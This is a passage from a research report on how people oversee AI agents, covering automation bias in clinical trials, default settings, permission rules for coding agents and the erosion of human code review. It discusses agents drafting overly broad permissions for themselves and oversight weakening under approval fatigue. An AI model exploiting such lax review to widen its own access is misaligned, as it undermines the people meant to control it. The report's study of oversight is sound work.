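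*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

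| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large. According to the review, the figures may not carry over to practice because the AI was simulated. The initial run of correct suggestions resembles a realistic case with permission rules, where a user accepts ten sensible proposals and then gets a bad one.

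#### Trials with wrong advice from language models

The mammogram suggestions were single ratings, but a language model also gives reasons, which might help people spot a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

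The researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations that half the physicians received for three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been about 28 points, assuming the errors didn't affect the other three.

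The trial had no group without AI, so part of the 14 points may be the lost benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* helps to fill this gap with a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made those decisions less accurate than they were with no advice. So some people who receive a bad suggestion abandon a correct answer they would have reached alone.

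Giving reasons doesn't reliably prevent this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect. Similarly, the short justification that the model writes in prompts like those in Codex may make the request easier to understand without making a bad rule easier to reject.

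By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found little sign that doctors simply copied a chatbot's assessments in real consultations. If they had, their notes should have looked different from those of doctors without the chatbot. A planned analysis could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. That is reassuring about everyday use, where doctors can question the patient in front of them. But the trial didn't plant wrong advice, so the notes could also look alike because the chatbot mostly agreed with what the doctors would have written.

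#### What the draft leaves unsaid

Automation bias is likely to make people miss the consequences a draft doesn't mention. When Codex displays "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?" and offers a rule for `npm install`, the question describes the current command but leaves out that the rule will apply in other projects and that installing a package can run code from its author. A user who relies on the tool to point out risks will assume there are none if it doesn't mention any.

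This prediction has limited direct support. The trials with planted errors mostly test commission, because participants received a wrong answer and chose whether to follow it. The evidence on omission that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites comes from aviation and monitoring tasks with non-AI automation. Like permission prompts, those tasks require a person to notice a problem that the machine doesn't signal. But a pilot has instruments that show the missing information, while a user who sees only a prefix has to work out which commands it covers.

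### An experiment that could separate the effects

If many people accept a broad draft, the cause could be anchoring, the default effect, automation bias, or the quality of the draft itself. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how broad the draft is, whether the prompt preselects it, and who participants are told wrote it.

Suppose participants supervise an agent that needs to read files in a software project. Their instructions make it clear that the agent should have access to one folder, `src`, and nothing else. The experiment could then assign them at random to different prompts:

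- The draft covers either a single subfolder of `src`, which is too narrow, or the whole project, which is too broad.
- The draft is either already filled in, so that pressing Enter saves it, or displayed above an empty box in which participants have to type a rule.
- The prompt attributes the draft either to an AI model or to a program that picked a folder at random.

This makes eight groups. A ninth group would write a rule without seeing a draft, which shows what people want when nothing influences them.

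| Comparison | If anchoring matters | If the default effect matters | If automation bias matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad or narrow draft, random source, empty box | Broader rules after the broad draft | No difference | No difference |
| Draft filled in or empty box, same draft, random source | Little difference | More people keep the draft exactly | Little difference |
| AI or random source, same draft, empty box | Little difference | No difference | Rules closer to the AI's draft, even though it is wrong |

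Because the box starts empty, every participant has to type a rule, and researchers can look for anchoring in everyone's answers. If the box were already filled in, they would have to look among the people who chose to edit, and those people may differ between the groups. For example, a broad draft might prompt only the most cautious participants to edit, and their narrow rules would hide the effect. The default also can't explain a difference, because doing nothing produces no rule.

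The random source serves the same purpose as Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. A draft that participants know to be arbitrary contains no advice, so a careful person would ignore it. If the draft still affects the participants' rules, they are anchoring.

One more comparison should vary both whether the draft is filled in and who supposedly wrote it, because an implied recommendation depends partly on trust in whoever made the choice. If filling in the draft has a larger effect when an AI supposedly wrote it than when a program picked it at random, the extra effect comes from the recommendation. The effect that remains with a random draft comes from effort or from the reference point. Researchers could separate those two by making keeping and changing the draft take the same number of keystrokes. Jachimowicz and colleagues called for roughly this kind of experiment, varying who set the default.

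People who follow an AI more than a random program aren't necessarily biased, since the AI is more likely to be right. A fairer test would compare an AI with a human colleague who has the same record, such as eight good drafts out of ten. If participants followed the AI more often, its reliability couldn't explain the difference. There is some reason to expect that they would. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes work by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to rely on it too much, even when it contradicted information they had in front of them.

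Errors of omission require a different test. The researchers could put a file of passwords inside the folder, then give one group a tool that normally warns about sensitive files but misses this one, and give another group no warning tool. If the group with the tool overlooks the file more often, the lack of a warning has made them less careful.

### Expertise, time pressure and accountability

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists and 37 among very experienced ones. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training in using AI didn't prevent a substantial loss of accuracy.

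Automation bias is weaker when experts do something close to their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker effects than the rest. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that a lack of motivation explains much of the bias in those studies.

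Programmers who confirm permission rules are doing their own work on their own projects, so on this evidence they should do better than online workers. But their expertise may not cover how a product matches rules to commands. A programmer may know `git` thoroughly and still not know whether a rule for `git push` also allows `git push --force`. Many agents now also serve people who don't program.

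*Stuck on Suggestions* found stronger anchoring when the experts were under time pressure. Approval prompts rarely have a deadline, but they interrupt a person who wants to get on with something else, and the agent does nothing until that person answers. The physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice with an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and few people would spend even one minute on a rule for `npm install`.

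The evidence on accountability is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and the survey's explanation is consistent with this. But small payments for accuracy didn't reduce Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring effect, and the 10-cent stakes didn't make people more willing to say "I don't know". One possible explanation is that incentives make people try harder, which helps if they can check the answer but does little if they can't, as when they don't know how far to adjust from an anchor.

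A person confirming a standing permission has only a weak incentive to check it carefully, because the harm may come months later and fall on a colleague.

### When following the draft is rational

Much of this behavior is arguably reasonable rather than biased. People have limited time, and a model that has read the project's files can often predict the next fifty commands better than the user can. If its drafts are usually good, accepting them is a sensible policy, even if it occasionally lets a bad rule through.

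The medical evidence partly supports relying on AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or second opinion. Ignoring the AI to avoid automation bias would have made these physicians perform worse.

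But people should rely more on good advice than on bad. In the study of 46 physicians, this difference was smaller when the advice came with a source that seemed to support it. Without such a source, physicians who had been wrong switched to correct advice 34% of the time, and physicians who had been right switched to incorrect advice 8% of the time. With one, the figures were 77% and 65%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 12. The comparison is rough, because participants rated whether a source supported the answer, and those who found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more favorably. Still, it suggests that supporting material can increase trust without improving people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

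A simple calculation shows when it is worth checking a draft. As before, let $g$ be the share of proposals that are well drawn and $b$ the chance that a person who checks still accepts a badly drawn one. Let $L$ be the expected cost of accepting a bad draft instead of a better one, and $k$ the cost of checking. If checking doesn't cause people to reject good drafts, it is worthwhile when

$$(1-g)(1-b)L > k.$$

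In the earlier case, where an unwanted action does $2,000 of harm, a rule for all of `git` has an expected cost of $200 and a rule for `git push` has one of $65, so $L$ is $135. Suppose checking a draft takes a minute, worth $1, and catches 80% of bad drafts. If one draft in ten is bad, checking saves $10.80 on average, well over the $1 it costs. If only one in a hundred is bad, it saves $1.08, which barely covers that cost. With an even better drafter, it would be rational to accept every rule unread.

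The calculation also shows why people who are bad at checking may be right to skip it. If they would catch only 13.6% of bad drafts, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, a check saves $1.84 if one draft in ten is bad and 18 cents if one in a hundred is bad. Telling them to be more careful would mostly waste their time unless they also had a better way to see what a rule covers.

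The defense of unread acceptance assumes, among other things, that the user has some idea of $g$. Experience is a poor guide to it, because a rule that is too wide seldom does visible harm. A user could accept a hundred bad drafts and conclude that the model is excellent. The radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions had better evidence, because they could look at each mammogram, but they were still unprepared for an AI that was wrong 30% of the time.

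The drafter's errors also shouldn't lean in one direction. If a user and a model make independent errors that average out to zero, with variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$, the best weight to give the model's answer is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_m^2}.$$

When both are equally accurate, this weight is one half, close to what the pathologists used. But if the model tends to propose rules that are too broad, averaging leaves half of that bias in every rule. To correct for it, the user would have to know that the model leans toward breadth and choose something narrower than the average.

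The right scope also differs from a diagnosis in that it depends partly on the user's preferences, such as how much they mind a prompt, a lost afternoon's work or an embarrassing email. The user is a better judge of these preferences than any model. A user can reasonably defer to the model on which commands a task will need and still reject the level of risk it proposes. But a prompt that offers one finished rule combines the two decisions, so the user can't accept one without the other.

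## Do people change the settings that software recommends?

Permission rules for AI agents are new, but phones, websites and cloud services have proposed settings to people for years. In some cases, researchers have recorded how many people kept the proposed settings, how many changed them, and how many later changed their minds.

### Recommended app permissions

The closest parallel is the Personalized Privacy Assistant, an Android app from Carnegie Mellon University that recommends which of a user's other apps should lose access to data such as location or contacts. Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested it with 72 people on their own phones (*Follow My Recommendations*, 2016). Of these, 49 used the assistant and 23 did not (Spice, *It's Automatic*, 2016). Users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations and later changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted, despite daily reminders about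 what their apps were doing.

A January 2016 draft of the study, *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, covers a smaller sample of 51 people but gives more detail. The assistant worked like this:

1. The researchers collected permission settings from 84 other Android users and sorted those users into seven profiles. The largest, with 67 people, was generally permissive.
2. A new user answered up to five yes-or-no questions about the apps on their phone.
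3. The assistant matched the user to a profile and listed the permissions that it recommended denying.
4. The user could accept the whole list, switch individual items back to "allow", or reject everything.

Of the 29 people who used the assistant, 13 got no recommendations, mostly because their answers were permissive or they had none of the apps in question. The other 16 received 167 recommendations and accepted 123 (73.7%). Seven people accepted everything, seven accepted some, and two accepted nothing, though those two had received only one recommendation each.

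Users accepted about three quarters of the individual recommendations, but fewer than half of users accepted their whole list unchanged. Someone with fifteen recommendations has fifteen chances to find one they dislike. An agent's approval prompt usually proposes one rule, so the figure for individual recommendations is probably the better comparison.

It is less clear how much the recommendations changed people's choices. A control group of 22 had the same screen for managing permissions but no recommendations. On the first day, they denied 101 permissions, or 4.6 each. The people with the assistant denied 208, or 7.2 each, including 85 that the assistant hadn't recommended denying. By the end of the study, the assistant's users had changed 8.6 settings on average and the control group 6.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who received at least one recommendation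 changed significantly more settings than the control group. But the assistant had given recommendations to the people whose answers were more protective, so they might have denied more than the control group even without its help.

The low rate of later changes is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it looks. Every recommendation was a denial, and the reminders showed people how often apps had used their data and sometimes why, which mainly gave them reasons to deny more access and little reason to reverse a denial. The control group undid 8 of the 140 denials they had made on their own (5.7%), and the assistant's users undid 5.6% of the denials they had accepted. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that people leave most settings alone once they have chosen, whoever proposed the setting.

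When people rejected a recommendation, they usually did so because it would restrict or break an app. They were well placed to notice this, because the study required "rooted" phones, which owners have unlocked to get deeper control of the system. Most participants were young men with technical interests. The researchers planted no bad recommendations, so the study can't show how many these users would have caught.

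To reverse a setting, people also have to know it exists. In a field study of 132 Android users, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) examined how aware people were of the permissions their apps already held and how they controlled those permissions.

### Consent banners

Cookie banners ask website visitors for permission to store tracking files on their devices. Some banners list several purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with a tick box for each. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes an experiment that rotated nine banners among about 36,000 visitors to a German e-commerce website. Two of the banners differed only in whether the boxes started ticked. The researchers compared the results with logs from Cookiebot, which supplies similar banners to other websites.

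| Share who accepted everything, out of those who accepted or declined everything | Boxes started unticked | Boxes started ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on the German website | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot's logs from 2,000 websites | 5.59% | 98.84% |

If the two groups in the experiment were alike, about 83% of these visitors would have accepted or declined depending only on how the boxes were initially set. This effect is far larger than the average in research on defaults. The Cookiebot figures are less reliable evidence that defaults cause people's choices, because website owners chose their own banners, but they cover about three million decisions and follow the same pattern.

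These percentages leave out the many visitors who ignored the banner. Among all visitors, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted all the ticked boxes. When the boxes started unticked, 1% to 4% ticked at least one. Most visitors had come from a search engine to find product information and left within ten seconds, so they had little reason to study a banner.

Some visitors edited the preselected choices. When the boxes named purposes, 6.9% unticked at least one, and when they named companies and services such as Facebook and YouTube, 10.0% did. The rate may have been higher because people find it easier to have an opinion about Facebook than about "social media", but the banner with company names also had more boxes to untick.

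In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin tested cookie banners on 563 people in the United States. A browser extension displayed the banners on thousands of websites and, where it could, passed each choice on to the site. The neutral version had buttons for accepting all cookies, rejecting all optional ones, and opening the settings. During a week of normal browsing, 61% of responses to this version accepted everything, 14% rejected everything and 22% closed the banner without choosing. Only about 3% of choices accepted just some kinds of cookies.

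Many people will accept cookies if it takes one click but won't go through a list to do it, so the near-zero acceptance of unticked boxes in Germany probably doesn't mean that almost everyone objects to them. Extra clicks also discouraged refusals. When Farronato and colleagues moved "reject all" into the settings menu, rejections during normal browsing fell from 14% to about 5%. Changing the order or color of the buttons had a much smaller effect, shifting acceptance by less than four percentage points.

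Closing a banner can also produce a setting the person didn't intend. In the survey, 52.2% of participants thought that closing it would reject cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. A log would record people who close the banner as keeping the default, although many of them believed they had refused.

Results from Farronato and colleagues also strongly support using standing permissions instead of demanding more individual decisions when a wrong decision does little damage, as with most cookies. Their participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each neutral banner. They estimate that a single browser-wide choice would be worth $3.70 more per person per week than even the best banner on every site, mostly because it saves time. This held even for people whose preferences varied between websites.

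### Trying the alternative

People may keep a default because they prefer it, have never tried anything else, or don't get around to changing it. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users, 96% of whom mainly used Google.

The researchers asked one group to choose their default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users switched to Bing. On its own, this result would suggest that nearly all of them had kept Google because they preferred it.

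They offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched. After the two weeks, the researchers asked them to choose again, without paying for either answer, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. Of the participants who actively chose to keep it, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Many people had therefore been choosing Google partly because they knew little about Bing, which asking them to choose would not have shown on its own.

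A third group received $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, after which the researchers did not intervene. Of the Google users who had accepted, 60% were still using Bing after two weeks and 46% after two months. Some had come to like it, but 42% of those who kept it said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to.

Comparing the two paid groups gives a rough measure of inertia. After two weeks, 60% of the people left alone were still on Bing, but only 33% of those who had to choose picked it. The effect of inertia is probably larger than this 27-percentage-point difference, because 81% of Google users had accepted the two-day offer, and that larger group presumably included more people who would have chosen Google again if asked.

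People can lose out by keeping a default even when changing it would be easy. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching search engines took negligible effort, but that 34% of users persistently gave no attention to the choice of search engine. In their model, making Bing the default in every browser would cost consumers an average of $73 a year each, because many people who strongly preferred Google would not switch back.

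The experiment suggests that people who have only used broad permission rules won't have an informed preference when asked to choose a scope. Someone who expects a narrow rule to cause endless prompts could test this by using one for a week, though a week is too short to learn much about the accidents it prevents.

### Proposals to narrow access in cloud accounts

Companies that rent computing services from Amazon or Google have to specify which people and programs may use which resources. These permissions are often much too broad, and both providers offer tools that propose narrower permissions.

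Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that suggests changes to roles, which are bundles of permissions. The tool compares the permissions in a role with those that the person or program holding it has used, normally over the last 90 days. A machine-learning model then predicts which unused permissions they are still likely to need. The tool may propose removing the role, replacing it with a narrower standard one, or creating a custom role, which the administrator can edit by adding or removing permissions. It changes nothing until the administrator decides whether to accept the proposal.

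Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered something similar since 2024. When its Access Analyzer finds unused permissions, AWS (2024) says, it recommends a refined policy that fits the recorded activity. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, explain one method for drafting such a policy. Let $P$ be the existing policy and $R$ the set of requests in the log. The method looks for a new policy $P'$ that satisfies

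$$R \subseteq \text{allowed}(P') \subseteq \text{allowed}(P).$$

Among the policies that keep the readable structure of $P$, it picks the one that allows least.

In their example, an instructor lets teaching assistants perform any read operation on anything in a course's storage. The log shows that they only downloaded files from the autumn term's folder. The refined policy allows only downloads from that folder, but it covers new files there too, so an assistant can still open next week's homework. The refined policy can't be broader than the original, and it must still allow the actions in the log. A coding agent's draft of its own permissions usually has neither limit.

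*Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of excess permissions in cloud applications, points out that logs miss parts of a program that haven't run yet. A tool that relies on logs might therefore propose removing a permission that a yearly backup needs. Google Cloud warns that applying a recommendation may cut off access that someone needs, and says customers might automate most recommendations but review the larger changes by hand.

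Published figures on what administrators do with these proposals are hard to find. Google Cloud logs each time someone applies or dismisses a recommendation, so it could presumably calculate an acceptance rate, but its documentation doesn't give one. D'Antoni and colleagues checked that their refined policies still allowed requests they had held back from the log. This is good evidence that an application would keep working under the new policy, but it doesn't show whether an administrator would accept the policy or notice a mistake in it.

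People may not narrow a broad draft later. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) says that AWS developers often attach overly permissive policies to get started and then put off refining them "indefinitely". The paper's tool writes a policy from an application's source code before the application runs. It deliberately includes every action the code might need and often leaves the resources as wildcards, so users are meant to narrow the result. The tool links each permission to the code that requires it, which should make narrowing easier. Its policies allowed about 60% fewer permissions than a set written by an expert developer, so they would be an improvement even if nobody narrowed them.

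### How well the comparison fits an agent's rule

These cases differ from an agent's proposed rule in ways that should affect how often people make a meaningful edit. A phone setting typically covers one app and one kind of data, and the user can switch it back, whereas an agent's rule may cover commands that nobody has thought of yet.

| What differs about an agent's rule | Likely effect on editing |
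|---|---|
| It covers an open-ended set of actions, few of them visible in the prompt | Fewer edits, because users can't object to an action they don't think of |
| Changing it may mean writing a new pattern | Fewer edits, because this takes more effort and knowledge than flipping a switch |
| The prompt interrupts other work | Fewer edits, because the user wants to get back to it |
| It grants access, while the phone assistant recommended removing it | Fewer edits at first and fewer reversals later, because a rule that is too wide doesn't break anything |
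| The model may draft it from one command without asking about the user's preferences | More edits, because more drafts will fit badly |
| An action it allows may do permanent damage | More edits, among users who recognize the danger |

The strongest evidence concerns the effects of effort and interruption. Hiding "reject all" behind another click eliminated most rejections, and rewriting a prefix rule takes more effort than clicking through a menu. In the same experiment, people closed 8% of neutral banners without choosing when they visited websites the researchers had assigned, but 22% during their own browsing. The phone users also made their choices on a screen devoted to privacy, where permission settings get about as much attention as they ever do.

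Whether a proposal denies too much or allows too much matters most for later corrections. If a phone user wrongly denies a map app access to their location, the map stops working properly and they know which setting to change. When a rule allows too much, no similar failure alerts the user. People who understand this should be more careful with the rule than with a phone setting, while people who know only that they can delete the rule later may be less careful.

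For the same reason, poor drafts will probably raise the editing rate mainly when they are too narrow, because overly narrow drafts cause extra prompts. Users' edits may therefore widen the agent's access on balance.

Phone users turned down 21% of recommendations, but people would probably edit an agent's rules less often than that. A phone permission is either on or off, so turning down a recommendation is the same as changing it. An agent's prompt usually lets the user turn down the rule and still approve the current command. People who dislike a broad rule may do that instead of editing it, much as people who disliked cookies pressed "reject all" and rarely opened the settings. People might therefore refuse many rules but edit few, so a study of agents' rules would need to count refusals and edits separately.

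## Do developers edit the changes that tools and AI propose in code review?

Code review is a well-documented case of people confirming work that a machine has drafted, and its records distinguish most refusals from edits. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits the new code as a pull request, which displays every added and deleted line. Other people can comment on it, ask for revisions or revise it themselves. Someone then merges the code into the project or closes the request without merging it. A reviewer can also attach a suggested change, which is a replacement for particular lines that the author can apply with one click. Coding agents now open pull requests too, and some companies have an AI write the suggested changes.

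Merging a pull request untouched is the equivalent of acceptance as is. The nearest thing to a meaningful edit is a revision that changes what the code does, so fixing the indentation wouldn't count. Researchers mostly rely on three measures, which all miss something:

- **Merge rate** is the share of pull requests that someone merges. It leaves out the reasons. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% failed for reasons of workflow, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% gave no visible reason.
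- **Share merged unchanged** is the share of merged pull requests with no further commits (saved sets of changes) after the first submission. It misses any corrections that the programmer made before opening the pull request. It also treats the programmer's own afterthoughts as edits, even if no reviewer asked for them.
- **Revert rate** is the share of merged pull requests that someone later undoes. It misses faults that people repair with a new change, as well as faults that nobody notices. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) adds that signs of trouble after a merge may come from a redesign rather than a defect.

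### How much agent-written code goes in unedited

The most useful comparison, from early 2025, is in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper matches 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers made without it in the same 157 projects.

| Outcome | Made with Claude Code | Made without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged unchanged | 261 (46%) | 302 (53%) |
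| Merged after further commits | 214 (38%) | 214 (38%) |
| Closed without merging | 92 (16%) | 51 (9%) |

The number of revised pull requests happens to be the same for the agent and the developers. The projects rejected more of the agent's pull requests than the developers' own, but did not revise them more often.

Watanabe and colleagues also classified the revisions to the agent's work. Of the 214 revised pull requests, 47.7% received a bug fix, 29.0% a documentation update, 27.1% restructuring and 23.4% a style change, and many received more than one of these. In one case, the agent's code only gave a warning when a file operation failed, and the revision made the program stop instead. If bug fixes are roughly the meaningful edits, about 18% of the original 567 pull requests had one before they were merged. Claude helped with at least some of the editing, since 88 of the 214 revised pull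 requests list it as a co-author of the revisions.

These figures don't show whether a reviewer prompted the changes. Peralta and colleagues looked for evidence of that in 364 merged pull requests from five agents. In 7.7% of them, the agent revised its code after feedback from a reviewer, and in another 7.7% a reviewer changed the code directly. In 79.1% there was no sign of either. The agents differed widely: reviewers visibly shaped 29 of 49 merged changes from GitHub's Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex. Some people may have corrected Codex's work before opening the pull request, which this method can't detect.

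Peralta and colleagues drew their sample from a public dataset of agents' pull requests, with their comments and reviews, described in *AIDev* (2026). Most studies of the dataset cover December 2024 to July 2025, when models were considerably weaker than they are now. The table below shows merge rates from one of these studies, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), beside a count that the programmer Simon Willison made with GitHub's search on 1 October 2025. Willison (2025) cautions that his search would miss a lot of Claude Code's work, and the products in both columns have since changed.

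| Agent | Merge rate in AIDev projects with over 100 stars | Merge rate in GitHub search, 1 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | Not counted |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 84.2% |
| Devin | 53.8% | Not counted |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 61.5% |
| Google Jules | Not counted | 78.5% |

Claude Code's merge rate differs by 25 percentage points between the columns. Stars are a rough measure of a project's popularity, and popular projects probably get more contributions from strangers and have stricter maintainers. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant influence on merging, for both agents' and people's code. Merge rates therefore partly reflect who submitted the code.

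People do reject agents' work when it comes from outside. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counted 3,225 fixes proposed by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude in its dataset, and projects had closed 46% of them without merging.

### When the person who asked also approves

The person who gives an agent its task usually receives its permission prompts, and now also approves much of the code that agents write. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests by Claude Code users from May to July 2026. The person who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Half of the merged pull requests were merged less than half an hour after they were opened.

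Hua could identify only pull requests whose description names the Claude model. These were about 1% of the merged pull requests made with Claude Code, and most were in the author's own projects. The half hour also excludes any time the author spent reading the code beforehand. But other records suggest the same thing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found no review comments on 50.2% of agents' pull requests, compared with 37.9% of people's. When an agent's pull request did get a review, the only reviewer was most often the person who had run the agent.

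*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out that a missing comment doesn't prove that nobody looked at a pull request. It also found that other AI agents had written the entire review in 57.6% of agents' pull requests that had a recorded review. It would therefore be a serious mistake to assume that a person checked every pull request with a review.

Hua's main experiment also shows that merge rates may be a poor measure of draft quality. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, so its users had to use weaker models. For 297 developers who had used it, Hua estimates that access to the stronger model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. These developers were already merging nearly 93% before the model came out, which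 left little room for improvement.

Hua thinks developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already handle. Alternatively, people who merge their own agent's work may not review it closely enough for its quality to affect whether they merge it. After five other model upgrades, the share of pull requests failing automated checks stayed about the same, which gives Hua's explanation some support. But the merge rate would be the same under either explanation.

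### AI-written fixes for review comments

At Meta, an AI system called MetaMateCR drafts code in response to reviewers' comments. If a reviewer asks the author to check that a value exists before using it, the system writes the lines that do this. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. A model judges whether the comment calls for a change to the code.
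2. If it does, another model drafts the change.
3. Meta's tools try to build the program and run tests and style checks. The draft stays hidden if it fails, unless the reviewer approves it.
4. The author can apply the draft with a click, dismiss it, or copy it into an editor and rework it.

In February 2025, authors applied the best model's draft for 19.7% of the comments that called for a change. In the other 80%, some authors refused the draft, some altered it, and some never saw it because it failed the checks. Meta counts a draft as applied if the author clicks "Accept" or if exactly the same text appears at the same place in the final code. If an author pastes in the draft and renames a variable, Meta's system may record it as discarded. So we can't tell from Meta's log how often authors meaningfully edited drafts, even though they could easily do so.

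The same model had reproduced the programmer's actual fix exactly in 68% of 206 test cases. Those cases had unusually clear comments, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that authors passed over some drafts they could have used. Maddila and colleagues mention a similar production system at Google but don't report how many of its suggestions people applied or changed.

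Meta also ran two randomized trials in late 2024 with an earlier model, GPT-4o. In the first, authors and reviewers saw the AI's drafts. Reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each change, and changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Meta's engineers found that reviewers were checking the drafts, although it was the author's job to accept or reject them. In the second trial, Meta collapsed the drafts by default for reviewers, and the slowdown mostly disappeared.

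This is fairly good evidence that professional programmers will check an AI's proposal when it is shown to them. But Meta treated the extra checking as a problem and changed the design to avoid it. That may have been the right decision, though the trials can't show whether it was, because they measured time and not defects.

### Review under a growing volume of code

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number each engineer merged. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

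| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Review by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Part of the overall decline occurred because the company began to approve some changes automatically. But even among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%.

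Reviewers don't seem to have gone easier on AI-written code than on human-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found about 9% more human comments on those labelled as AI-written. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The more likely problem is that AI produces more code than the available reviewers can read carefully, which is much like approval fatigue.

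Individual reviewers also change with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects went down over the period, so these reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

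Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers had learned that the code deserved more trust, they were giving in to a growing backlog, or they were approving out of habit. They favor habit, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument isn't very convincing, because a sensible person inspects a reliable source less, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time, so the study establishes that reviewers' behavior changed but not that they became careless.

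Companies have responded by taking people out of some reviews. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that approves changes it rates as low-risk and reports a 35% cut in review time. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers altogether, because compulsory human review of AI-written code creates only "the appearance of assurance". The evidence from He and colleagues lends this some support, since an approval without comment may mean very little.

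But the case for replacing people with AI reviewers is weaker for permission rules than for code, because an AI can't run a test to find out how much risk the user will accept.

### Reviewers given wrong information

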